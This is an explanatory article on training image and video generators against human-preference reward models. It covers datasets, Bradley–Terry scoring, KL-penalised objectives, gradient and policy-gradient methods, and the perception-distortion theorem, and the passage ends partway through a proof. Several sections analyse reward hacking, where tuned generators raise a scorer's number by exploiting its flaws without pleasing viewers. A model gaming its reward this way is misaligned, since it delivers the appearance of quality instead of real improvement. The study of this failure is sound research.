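# Training image and video generators on human visual preference, and the gap between how good the results look and how accurate they are

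## How image and video generators are trained on human visual judgements

Text-to-image and text-to-video generators are neural networks that produce a picture or a clip from a written description, called a prompt. Developers first train them on very large collections of captioned images, and commonly add a later stage called preference training, or preference alignment. In this stage, people compare images for the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and scores new images. The developers then adjust the generator so that its images score higher.

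A picture can win such a comparison despite containing a mistake. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) gave their paid judges instructions that included two pictures for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head". The better-looking picture gave the cat elf ears instead of horns. The other was blurred, with repeated parts and a badly malformed body. Judges were to rank the elf-eared cat first, following the general rule that an attractive, undistorted image beats a blurred or distorted one even if the uglier image follows the prompt more closely.

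People use the word "quality" to mean perceived quality, prompt faithfulness or fidelity. Perceived quality is how good a picture looks to a viewer, which researchers usually measure by ratings or by choices between two outputs. The elf-eared cat has higher perceived quality than the malformed one. Prompt faithfulness is how well the picture matches the user's text, and the elf-eared cat fails on this measure because it has no horns. Fidelity is agreement with something a person can check: the original scene when a program sharpens a photograph, the source image when it edits one, or the facts about the thing depicted. No original horned cat exists, so the two pictures can only be checked against cat anatomy, which the malformed cat violates badly and the elf-eared cat mildly.

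Statistical realism is how closely the distribution of a generator's outputs matches that of real images, so it applies to a collection of images rather than a single one. Judging it for cats would require thousands of generated cats, to check whether their colours, poses and backgrounds vary as they do in photographs. The theoretical literature on image restoration calls this "perceptual quality", which is misleading because measuring it doesn't require a viewer. Usefulness is how well an output serves a task. An illustrator who needs a horned cat can't use a prettier picture of a cat without horns, while someone making a greeting card may not mind.

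### From noise to picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both learn by undoing damage. The developers take a real image, mix random noise into it, and train the network to work out what the noise did. In the flow-matching version, as Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, set it out, the mixture at noise level t is

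x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · x_1

where x_0 is the clean image, x_1 is pure noise, and t runs from 0 to 1. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and the caption, and learns to predict the direction from image to noise, x_1 − x_0. The penalty is the squared error of that prediction. A diffusion model uses other mixing weights and usually predicts the noise itself, but the idea is the same.

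Generation runs the process backwards. The program starts from pure noise, takes the network's estimate of the direction, moves a small step the opposite way, and repeats this dozens of times. Usually the steps happen in a compressed "latent" version of the image, which a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end. The starting noise strongly influences the overall layout, as Wu and colleagues observed with Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator. The quality of the final picture becomes clear only late in the process. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) scored the network's running prediction of the final picture over 40 steps. Every prediction scored low up to step 15, and the scores distinguished good outcomes from bad ones only after about step 30. Video generators apply the same procedure to many frames together.

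A further setting, classifier-free guidance, controls how hard the prompt pulls. At each step the program runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + w · (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

At w = 1, this is the ordinary estimate for the prompt. Users typically set w much higher; Wu and colleagues used 7.5 for their Stable Diffusion images. Increasing the guidance makes the subject clearer, but high settings can also oversaturate colours. Oversaturated colours therefore don't prove that a generator was trained on human preferences, because high guidance can produce them without that training.

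Changing the guidance setting can also move perceived quality and statistical realism in opposite directions. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) took three generators at three guidance settings each and had people rank the nine resulting images for each of 100 captions. They compared the rankings with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of statistical realism that compares the mean and covariance of features a recognition network extracts from real and generated images. Generators with better FID won less often in the human rankings, with a correlation of −0.900. Kirstain and colleagues suggest that stronger guidance gives more vivid images, which people tend to like but which look less like the everyday photographs in the comparison set. The exact figure deserves little weight because the study covered only nine generator settings and the raters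 were the researchers' friends and colleagues. The direction is plausible, though, and agrees with their finding that ordinary users usually preferred images at a guidance setting of 9 to images at 3.

### Where preference training comes in

A generator's training has roughly three stages. In pretraining, the network trains on captioned images, mostly from the web, and learns nearly everything it can draw. Many developers then fine-tune it on a smaller, selected set. Preference training comes last, as part of post-training.

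Human judgements also influence training before the last stage, however. Wu and colleagues note that the data for Stable Diffusion was cleaned partly with an automatic aesthetic scorer fitted to human ratings. Fine-tuning on selected images can use a reward model too. In one recipe that Xu and colleagues reproduced, the reward model scores several generated images per prompt. The highest-scoring images are added to the new training set with their prompts unchanged, and the lowest-scoring ones are added with "Weird image." in front of the prompt, so that the network learns what to associate with that label. Their version used 10,000 images of each sort and 20,000 ordinary pretraining images.

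Post-training skips building a dataset and changes the generator directly to raise the score, either by following the score's gradient or by reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization, another family of methods, learns from the human choices without a separate reward model. Some of these methods also work for video. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes DanceGRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, as applying to both image and video generators.

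People tend to prefer the results, by a margin that depends on the method. When Xu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with their own reward model, its images beat the untuned generator's in 58% of comparisons on real users' prompts. Generating 64 images and keeping the one with the highest score did better, at 73%, but it takes 64 times as much computation per picture. That extra computation is a good part of the reason for training the preference into the generator.

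### Who judges, and on what question

The large public datasets differ in who judges the images. Kirstain and colleagues built a web application and advertised it on social media. Anyone with a Gmail or Discord account could type a prompt, receive two images, and pick one or declare a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the comparisons continued until the user changed the prompt. It gave users no criteria for choosing. Because users judged images they had requested themselves, their choices may reflect intentions that the prompts only partly express. The version used in the published experiments had 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users. A later release has 851,293 pairs, according to *FestDPO* (2026). Volunteers also skew the data toward some prompts. Wu and colleagues found that 34.9% of the examples came from prompts that recur more than 50 times.

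Xu and colleagues hired annotators through a professional company and gave them a long document of instructions. Annotators first rated each image from 1 to 7 on match with the text, fidelity and overall quality, and ticked boxes for problems such as malformed bodies. They then ranked four to nine images by dragging them into five slots, with at most two in a slot. In most cases they were supposed to give fidelity and harmlessness more weight than match with the text, with an exception for images that matched the text clearly better and were only slightly deficient otherwise.

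In that document, "fidelity" at first means something close to factual correctness, such as Spider-Man having two legs and a unicorn having one horn. The rating scale then combines this with how good the picture looks. The top mark requires "No image errors, beautiful and coordinated pictures", while the example for the middle mark, 4 out of 7, is an otherwise well-composed picture of a car whose tyres have visibly come away from the body. A reward model fitted to these marks cannot recover how much of each mark was for beauty and how much was for accuracy.

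For the Human Preference Dataset v2 (HPDv2), Wu and colleagues employed 57 contractors without special training in art, 50 of them as labellers. The labellers ranked groups of images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", considering both image quality and how well each image matched the prompt. If two images were about equally attractive, labellers were to choose the one that matched the prompt better, so prompt faithfulness served largely as a tie-breaker. One person ranked each group of four images in the training data, which yields six pairs per group. Ten people ranked each group in the test set.

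Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) introduced the successor, HPDv3, in *HPSv3*. They admitted only judges who agreed with a panel of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 trial pairs, and had 9 to 19 people judge each pair on aesthetics, match with the prompt and overall coherence. They added choices that users of the commercial generator Midjourney had already made, and 57,759 photographs to mark the upper end of quality. They chose the photographs by running an aesthetic scorer over each category and keeping the top tenth, so the new dataset's standard for high quality depends on an older model's scores. For training, they kept only the pairs on which judges agreed strongly (they give the threshold as 90% in one place and 95% in another). This removes careless labels, but it must also remove many pairs on which reasonable people differ.

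None of this shows how closely the judges looked at the images. Kirstain and colleagues banned users who judged "at an unreasonably fast pace", without giving a figure, and conceded that some may have chosen without due care. Neither they nor Wu and colleagues report how long judges spent on an image or whether they could enlarge it, and Wu and colleagues say they did not study how image resolution affects preference. This matters a great deal for errors such as a sixth finger or a garbled shop sign, because the same kind of record results whether a judge saw two small pictures for a few seconds or magnified both.

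More recent work collects judgements on narrower questions. Annotators for *Z-Reward* (2026) score images in half-point steps on four separate scales: match with the text, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. They can compare several images for the same prompt while adjusting their scores, but the trained scorer receives only one image at a time.

### Turning choices into a score

The usual way to get from choices to scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each image gets a number r, and the chance that a judge prefers image A to image B depends only on the difference:

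P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. The researchers fit the reward model by adjusting the network to make the choices people made as likely as possible.

Take two images that differ only in that A is more saturated, and suppose 60 of 100 judges choose A. The fit is best when the formula gives A a probability of 0.6. Rearranging, the score gap is the logarithm of the odds:

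r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.405

If 90 of the 100 judges had chosen A, the gap between the two scores would be ln(9), or about 2.2. The gap reflects only how often A won, not why it won, whether the 60 judges who actually chose A cared much, or whether the other 40 had noticed that the colours were wrong for the scene. Adding 10 to both scores changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the difference between the scores.

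Few pairs get 100 judges, and each pair in the HPDv2 training data got only one, so the network has to generalise across similar pairs. If the more saturated image wins 60% of the time across many otherwise similar comparisons, the network learns to score it about 0.405 higher, even though no single pair showed a 60:40 split. The pooled score also combines the judgements of people with opposite tastes. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) instead fits separate rewards to the 631 most active Pick-a-Pic users, which is possible because that dataset keeps anonymous user identifiers.

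Kirstain and colleagues vary the formula by counting a tie as half a win for each image, which pulls the two scores together. Ma and colleagues have the network output a mean and a spread for each image, so its scores can be less certain for hard cases. This raised accuracy on their test pairs from 76.3% to 76.9%. The choice of underlying network made a bigger difference, as accuracy was 63.5% with CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images to captions.

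"Accuracy" in these papers means agreement with human choices. Kirstain and colleagues call their model superhuman because it correctly predicted 70.5% of users' choices, compared with 68.0% for human annotators. But the annotators were guessing strangers' preferences, and a model can do that well without being able to count the fingers in an image.

Low input resolution further limits what the scorer can learn. Wu and colleagues' scorer takes images at 224 pixels a side, so a finger 20 pixels wide in a 1,024-pixel picture shrinks to a little over 4 pixels. At the 448 pixels that Ma and colleagues use, it is still under 9. Even if every judge had zoomed in and rejected the picture because of a bad hand, the scorer would have little detail from which to learn the reason.

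### The reward models that recur

Five scorers appear repeatedly in the research. The oldest, the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, scores the image without using the prompt. The account of its training here comes second-hand from Wu and colleagues.

| Reward model | Year | Human judgements behind it | Underlying network | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | 2022 | Absolute ratings of photographs (the AVA dataset) and of generated images (Simulacra) | Small network on top of CLIP | Wu and colleagues |
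| ImageReward | 2023 | 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts, paid annotators | BLIP, an image-and-text model | Xu and colleagues |
| PickScore | 2023 | 583,747 choices by users of the Pick-a-Pic application | CLIP | Kirstain and colleagues |
| HPSv2 | 2023 | 645,090 pairs from HPDv2, paid annotators | CLIP | Wu and colleagues |
| HPSv3 | 2025 | 1.17 million pairs from HPDv3 (1.5 million by another figure in the same paper) | Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model | Ma and colleagues |

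HPSv3 predicts human preferences better than the four older models. On the HPDv3 test pairs, it is right 76.9% of the time, compared with 65.6% for PickScore, 65.3% for HPSv2, 59.9% for LAION-Aesthetics and 58.6% for ImageReward. This comparison favors HPSv3 because it was trained on the same dataset, but it also leads on the Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2 test sets.

Several of the older scorers are still used as training targets. Mao and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3 against PickScore in late 2025, and describe human-preference models, including HPS, PickScore and aesthetic predictors, as the main type of reward for image generators. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator against HPS in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, and their survey of methods pairs Flow-GRPO with PickScore and DanceGRPO with HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2. There is less evidence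 that ImageReward is still a target, as the same survey lists it only with Xu and colleagues' own method and one reinforcement-learning method. One attraction of the older scorers is surely how little compute they need. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore in under an hour on eight processors, and a small scorer needs little compute to rate the many thousands of images that a training run produces.

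The newer scorers are built on vision-language models, which are large language models that also accept images. Some, like HPSv3, replace the part that writes text with one that outputs a number. Others give the model a question about the image and use the probability it assigns to an answer such as "yes" as the score. UnifiedReward analyses the image and then writes out a score. Liu and colleagues say these scorers are more accurate and robust than the CLIP-based ones but require substantially more computation. Their own alternative, trained on about 0.8 million HPDv3 pairs, scores the compressed latent image directly, without decoding it to pixels.

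Some new generators are also trained on the old human choices directly, without a scorer. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) still trains on the first release of Pick-a-Pic, in which the competing images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and other models in use in 2023.

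## Theory: how optimising a score amplifies appealing features

Even if people's preference for the more saturated of two images is only 60:40, training a generator on a score that reflects it can make almost every image strongly saturated. How saturated the images become depends on what the training maximises and on how much information the training method can get about the scorer.

### The objective and its solution

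Let p be the distribution of images that the tuned generator produces for a prompt, and p_ref the distribution that the reference model produces. The reference model is the generator as it was before preference training. Let r(x) be the reward model's score for image x. The usual objective is:

maximise E_p[r(x)] − β · KL(p || p_ref)

The first term is the average score of the tuned generator's images. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p has moved from p_ref:

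KL(p || p_ref) = E_p[ln(p(x) / p_ref(x))]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the tuned generator produces images that the reference model rarely made. Researchers call the whole term, including the multiplier β, the KL penalty. It discourages the generator from moving away from the reference model, and a larger β makes this effect stronger.

To find the best p, put both terms under one average:

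E_p[r(x) − β · ln(p(x) / p_ref(x))] = −β · E_p[ln(p(x) / (p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β)))]

The expression p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its total, Z, fixes that:

p*(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes β · ln Z − β · KL(p || p*). Z does not depend on p, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when p equals p*.

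Training therefore changes how often the generator makes images it could already produce. If people prefer one image to another 60:40, the Bradley–Terry formula puts their scores 0.405 apart. If the reference model makes both equally often, the tuned generator at β = 1 makes the higher-scoring image 1.5 times as often as the other. At β = 0.1, it makes that image 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, times as often.

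The solution also suggests a way to train. Developers can generate images, weight each by its exponentiated score, and repeat the ordinary denoising training on the weighted set. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) calls this reward-weighted regression and notes that it is only a rough approximation for diffusion models, because the denoising loss does not exactly measure how probable an image is.

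### A worked example with saturation

Suppose the saturation s of the reference model's images follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that the score rises by 0.405 per standard deviation, so r(s) = 0.405s. The tuned distribution is then proportional to

exp(−s²/2) · exp(0.405s/β)

Completing the square shows that this is another normal distribution with the same spread and a mean of 0.405/β. At β = 1, the average image is 0.405 standard deviations more saturated than before, which a casual viewer might not notice. At β = 0.1, the shift is about 4.05 standard deviations, and tuning raises the share of images more than two standard deviations above the reference model's average from 2.3% to 98%.

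This would be fine if viewers always liked more saturation. Suppose instead that their true liking is

0.405 · (s − s²/2)

which peaks at one standard deviation above average and falls after that. The score is a good approximation of this curve for ordinary images. If one image is half a standard deviation below average and another is half a standard deviation above, the curve gives exactly the 60:40 split. A straight line fitted to the curve by least squares, over the reference model's images, also has a slope of 0.405. The scorer is therefore about as good as a straight-line scorer can be on the images that judges compared.

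The averages below use the unrounded value of ln(1.5) for 0.405.

| | Average saturation | Average score | Average true liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| β = 1 | 0.41 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| β = 0.405 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| β = 0.2 | 2.03 | 0.82 | −0.21 |
| β = 0.1 | 4.05 | 1.64 | −1.89 |

The score rises with every reduction in β. True liking rises at first, is highest when the average image is at the peak of the curve, and falls back to roughly its starting level at β = 0.2. At β = 0.1, the average score has risen by 1.64, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 84% against the reference model, but average true liking has fallen by 1.69, which corresponds to a win rate of about 16%.

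### What drives the result

The most important assumption is that the score keeps rising where liking falls. If the scorer matched the true curve exactly, training at β = 0.1 would give an average saturation of 0.80 and raise average liking to 0.15. A low β therefore does harm here only because the score is wrong about very saturated images. Real scorers are neural networks, so their scores need not follow a straight line and may level off or fall, but few human judgements constrain them on images unlike those in their training data.

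The example also assumes that the reference model sometimes makes extremely saturated images. The solution multiplies existing probabilities, so an image that the reference model never makes still has zero probability after tuning. At β = 0.1, only about one reference image in 40,000 is at least as saturated as the average tuned image. If real saturation has a ceiling at, for example, three standard deviations, the tuned average must be below that ceiling.

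The strength of the penalty depends on the scale of the score as well as on β. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a β of 0.1 may be a stronger penalty in one study than in another.

The formula also gives the result of perfect optimisation, but real training runs often stop well before reaching it. Methods that apply the penalty at each denoising step cannot change which starting noise the program draws, so if the finished picture still depends on that noise, even a perfect run ends somewhat away from p*.

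Real images vary in many ways at once. If the score adds up several independent features, each normally distributed, each one shifts by its own weight divided by β. A feature with no weight doesn't shift, so training on a scorer that ignores hands would produce more saturated images with hands as bad as before. But if correct hands are less common in saturated images, hands get worse even though the scorer doesn't penalise good ones. With a correlation of −0.3 between saturation and hand quality, hand quality at β = 0.1 would shift by −0.3 × 4.05, or about −1.2 standard deviations.

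### Passing the score's gradient back through the sampler

*Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) points out that a person's choice between two pictures has no gradient, but the reward model that imitates such choices does. Because the reward model is a neural network, a program can calculate how a tiny change to each part of the image would change the score, then trace that effect back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights.

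Xu and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, reward feedback learning (ReFL), alongside ImageReward in 2023. ReFL starts from random noise and denoises normally until it reaches a randomly chosen step near the end. It then predicts the clean image in one jump, scores the prediction, and adjusts the generator's weights to raise the score, calculating the gradient through that one prediction only. It uses late steps because the scores of early predictions are a poor guide to the finished picture.

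In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) scored the final image and passed the score's gradient back through all 50 sampling steps, a method called direct reward fine-tuning (DRaFT). Doing this naively takes a great deal of memory. They reduced this by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices, a technique called LoRA, and by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them.

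Passing the gradient through fewer steps worked better. Gradients grew very large when traced through many steps, which probably made training unstable. The DRaFT-K variant uses only the last K steps, and K = 1 made the most efficient use of computation. Another variant, DRaFT-LV, adds fresh noise to the finished image several times, denoises each copy once, and combines the gradients to make the estimate less variable.

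Training through the last step also affects the earlier steps, because the same network runs at every step. Clark and colleagues found that the trained matrices had to be switched on for at least the final 10 to 20 steps to change the images substantially.

The main DRaFT objective is the average score alone, without a KL penalty. This corresponds to β = 0, where the saturation example has no finite solution because more saturation always scores higher. In practice, the model's drift from its starting point is limited by training length, the learning rate, the limited capacity of the added matrices, and a weight-decay term that pulls the weights back towards their original values.

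These methods can exploit a scorer's weaknesses most directly. If a fine texture raises the score without making the picture better, the gradient shows how to add more of it. Clark and colleagues demonstrated this with an image classifier instead of a preference model. They gave the generator prompts such as "mouse" and trained it to produce images that the classifier would label "cat". The animals mostly kept their shapes but acquired cat-like textures, because this classifier relies heavily on texture.

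ReFL and DRaFT date from 2023, but direct gradients are still in use. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train against several scorers at once in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, using a setup based on DRaFT-K.

### Treating denoising steps as actions

The other way to train against a scorer needs no gradient from it. Black and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), building on earlier work by Fan and Lee. They treat image generation as a sequence of decisions. At each step, the model takes the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and its action is the slightly cleaner image it produces. The model receives a score only after the last step.

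This works because each step of the sampler they use is random in a simple way. The network predicts an average for the next image, and the program adds normally distributed noise of a known size. The program can therefore calculate exactly how probable each step was, even though it can't calculate the probability of the finished image. The gradient of the average score J is:

∇J = E[ r(x_0, c) · Σ_t ∇ ln p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

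Here c is the prompt, x_0 is the finished image, and θ is the generator's weights. The sum gives the direction in which to change the weights to make the same sequence of steps more likely, and the score determines how far to move them in that direction. If an image scores well, training makes all the steps that led to it more likely.

Generating images is slow, so Black and colleagues also used a version that makes several updates from one batch. The generator changes after it makes the images, and the method corrects for this using the ratio of each step's new probability to its old one. It clips the ratio when it moves too far from 1, so that a single batch cannot change the generator too much.

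The scorer can be any program that returns a number. Black and colleagues, for instance, used the size of the image file after JPEG compression as one of their rewards. This matters for accuracy because many correctness checks are rules without a useful gradient. For example, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewards a generator for drawing the requested number of objects and spelling the words on a sign correctly.

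#### From DDPO to Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO

Flow-GRPO adapts this approach to flow-matching generators, which normally use no randomness after the initial noise, so the same starting noise always produces the same image. Policy-gradient methods such as DDPO need random steps to try alternatives and calculate how likely each was. Liu, Liu and colleagues therefore add noise at every step and adjust the predicted direction to compensate, which in theory leaves the distribution of images at each noise level unchanged.

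A round of training goes as follows:

1. The generator makes a group of G images for the same prompt.
2. The reward model scores each finished image.
3. The program compares each score R_i with the rest of the group and calculates its advantage, A_i.
4. It makes the steps behind images with positive advantages more likely, and the steps behind images with negative advantages less likely, subject to clipping and the KL penalty.

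The advantage is:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

If four images have saturations of −1, 0, 0 and 1, and nothing else affects their scores, the scores are −0.405, 0, 0 and 0.405. Their standard deviation is 0.287, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If people preferred the more saturated image only 51% of the time, the score would rise by 0.04 per standard deviation of saturation instead of 0.405. The advantages would still be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation of the scores removes the information about how weak the preference was.

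This adds a form of amplification that the formula for p* does not include. It is strongest when the images in a group are otherwise about equally good. If they also differ in a feature that affects the score more, that feature dominates the standard deviation and saturation has little effect. A generator that has already learned to draw the requested objects may therefore get much of its remaining training signal from small differences in style.

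Flow-GRPO's KL penalty is proportional to the squared difference between the directions that the tuned generator and the reference model predict at each step. Clipping instead compares the generator with its own recent version. It limits the size of each update, but many small updates in the same direction can still move the generator far from the reference model. If the program makes only one update from each batch, the probability ratio that clipping limits is always 1, so clipping has no effect. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) explains that the method is then an ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty.

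DanceGRPO, also from 2025, uses the same conversion to random steps, according to *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025). It can train against several scorers by adding up their advantages. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2025) report in *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* that DanceGRPO sets β to zero, which removes the penalty. They do the same because they find it makes training more stable. Some methods therefore omit the penalty from the usual objective, and nothing in what remains stops the model in the saturation example from increasing saturation indefinitely.

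Methods of this type now dominate research on reinforcement learning for flow-matching generators, and much recent work tries to improve how they assign credit. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO give every step in generating a picture the same advantage, even though some steps may have helped and others hurt. *DenseGRPO* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the finished picture's score before and after each step and credits the step with the difference. This gives the generator more precise information about which steps raised the score, but doesn't make the score a better measure of what viewers like.

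Policy-gradient methods get less information about a scorer's weaknesses than direct-gradient methods do, because they receive only one number per picture. They can exploit a weakness only after generating a picture that happens to show it. Training then makes similar pictures more common, so the next batch contains more of them, including some that are more extreme. Training can eventually reach extreme saturation even if no picture in the first batch shows it.

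### Learning from pairs without a separate scorer

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, starts from the same solution and turns it around. Solving the formula for p* for the score gives:

r(x) = β · ln(p*(x) / p_ref(x)) + β · ln Z

An image's score can therefore be read off from how much more likely the tuned generator makes it than the reference model did. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Z is the same for both images because they share a prompt, so it cancels:

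P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [ln(p(A)/p_ref(A)) − ln(p(B)/p_ref(B))]))

Training adjusts the generator until this formula matches people's choices as well as possible, without generating any new images.

Wallace and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to image generators as Diffusion-DPO. They use denoising error as a substitute for the probability of a finished image, which is impractical to calculate. The program adds noise to the preferred and the rejected image, and both the tuned generator and the reference model predict that noise. The training loss falls when the tuned generator improves on the reference model more for the preferred image than for the rejected one.

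The amplification also occurs without a reward model. If people choose the more saturated image 60% of the time, the two logarithms differ by 0.405/β in the best fit. At β = 0.1, the preferred image again becomes about 58 times as likely relative to the other. The problem can be worse when each pair has only one judgement, as in the HPDv2 training data. A generator with enough capacity to memorise the pairs can always reduce its loss by widening the gap further, as if everyone would have agreed with that one judge.

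Diffusion-DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, so it can't exploit a strange texture that such a model happens to overrate. It still learns whatever distinguished the winning images from the losing ones, including saturation and smooth skin. The generator also gets no feedback on the images it makes during training. Its output moves away from the images in the fixed dataset, which Zhou and colleagues describe as distribution shift. If the output becomes more saturated than any image in the dataset, there is no human judgement of such images to correct it.

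Recent work such as *Towards General Preference Alignment* still uses this approach. Other recent methods alternate between generating new pairs and training on them, which reduces the distribution shift, but someone or something must judge the new pairs.

### Whether direct gradients are easier to exploit

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking than policy gradients because the first two have direct access to the reward model's gradients. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure, or while making that worse.

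This is plausible because a direct gradient carries more information than a policy gradient. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. A direct gradient gives the effect of each number on the score, while a policy gradient uses only the score of the whole image.

In the saturation example, a second, independent feature, such as a faint high-frequency pattern, might raise the score by a hundredth as much as saturation does per standard deviation. The direct gradient measures this effect exactly from one image. With the policy gradient, the effect has to be separated from the much larger effect of saturation, which takes about 10,000 images, with one score per image, before the signal is as large as the noise. Direct gradients therefore make it easy to exploit weak quirks of the scorer that are hard to find by trial and error.

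Zhang and colleagues' comparison gives the idea some support. They tuned Stable Diffusion 2 against ImageReward with several methods and had people compare the results. ReFL had the highest average score on prompts from real users, 1.29, but human judges ranked it fourth of five. Their own policy-gradient method scored only 0.85 but ranked first. The comparison with DRaFT is more informative, because DRaFT scored nearly the same as their method, 0.82, but ranked third. They also show ReFL and DRaFT images with excessive detail and high-frequency noise.

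But the methods differed in more than their access to gradients. Zhang and colleagues kept the original denoising loss in their objective to prevent over-optimisation, whereas DRaFT, as Clark and colleagues describe it, has no such term. The difference in human rankings could come from that safeguard. Zhang and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis.

Theory also gives a reason for doubt. With a random sampler and a differentiable score, a direct gradient through all the steps and a policy gradient estimate the same quantity. In the saturation example, the direct gradient is 0.405 for every image, while the policy gradient varies between images but averages 0.405. Given enough images, both lead to the same result. Generating enough is feasible, since Zhang and colleagues generated 2,048 images per training iteration and would pass 10,000 in five iterations.

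This equivalence does not hold for the most widely used versions, ReFL and DRaFT with a small K, because they leave most of the denoising steps out of the gradient. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient through the last step alone was nearly at right angles to the gradient through more than 30 steps. Some of what Zhang and colleagues attribute to gradient access might come from leaving out those steps. The last steps mostly settle texture and colour, so a gradient through them is probably better at adding detail than at correcting the number of fingers.

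Policy gradients alone don't prevent reward hacking either. When Liu, Liu and colleagues removed the KL penalty from Flow-GRPO, training on PickScore made the outputs converge on a single style, and training on object counts lowered separate measures of image quality. The penalty may matter more than the type of gradient for preventing reward hacking.

Ba and colleagues offer a competing explanation, that scorer quality is a main cause. They classify a scorer as weak or strong by how often it predicts human choices. CLIP (60%) and HPS (73%) are weak, and two others (about 88%) are strong. They report that the weak scorers are susceptible to reward hacking and that the strong ones give more stable training. They pass gradients directly from the scorers in both cases, so gradient access cannot explain the difference. However, one of the strong scorers and one of the two test datasets come from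 Ba's own earlier work, so the classification needs independent confirmation.

They also blame the practice of pushing every prompt towards the same maximum score. The loss they criticise subtracts the score from that maximum, which is a constant and so has no effect on the gradient. Their more convincing argument is that some prompts have a lower attainable score than others. Once a prompt's images are as good as they can be, training continues to push the score up, which it can only do by exploiting the scorer's errors.

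A fair test of the gradient-access hypothesis would train the same generator twice, once with direct gradients and once with policy gradients, using the same prompts, scorer and KL penalty, until both versions reached the same average score. If viewers then liked the two sets of images equally, the hypothesis would be wrong, and speed would be the only important difference between the methods. Clark and colleagues raised the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster with direct gradients than DDPO did with policy gradients, so a developer who trains with both methods for the same length of time will usually push the direct method much further into the range where a higher score no longer means that viewers like the images more.

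## Theory: why realistic detail and accuracy pull apart

A generator can produce convincing but wrong detail even without training on preferences. The clearest theory of this comes from image restoration, where a program tries to recover an original picture from a blurred, noisy or shrunken copy. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved that there is a limit to how accurate and how realistic the results can be at once. A program at that limit can improve either accuracy or realism only by worsening the other.

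### What the theorem states

Let X be the original picture, Y the degraded one, and X̂ the program's output. The program sees only Y. Blau and Michaeli measure fidelity by the distortion, which is the average dissimilarity between output and original:

E[Δ(X, X̂)]

Δ can be any measure that is never negative and is zero for identical images. The most common choice is the squared difference between pixel values.

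They measure statistical realism by a distance d(p_X, p_X̂) between the distribution of real images and the distribution of outputs. One such distance comes from a guessing game. An observer sees a picture that is equally likely to be real or restored, and has to say which it is. An ideal observer, who knows both distributions, is right with probability

½ + ½ · d_TV(p_X, p_X̂)

where d_TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Human viewers are not ideal observers, so restored images may fool them well before the distributions match.

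Realism alone is easy to achieve. A program that ignores its input and returns a random photograph is perfectly realistic and almost always wrong. The theorem is about the best realism that any method can reach when its distortion is at most D:

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂) subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

Blau and Michaeli prove that P(D) never rises as D grows. They also prove that P(D) is convex if d is convex in its second argument, as most distances in common use are.

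The proof is short. Allowing more distortion only adds methods to choose from, so the best one cannot get worse. For convexity, take the best method at distortion D₁ and the best at D₂, and for each picture use the first with probability λ and otherwise the second. The combined method has a distortion of at most λD₁ + (1 − λ)D₂. Its outputs are a mixture of the two methods' outputs, so the convexity of d limits their distance from real images to λP(D₁) + (1 − λ)P(D₂). The best method at that distortion must do at least as well:

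P(λD₁ + (1 − λ)D₂) ≤ λP(D₁) + (1 − λ)P(D₂)

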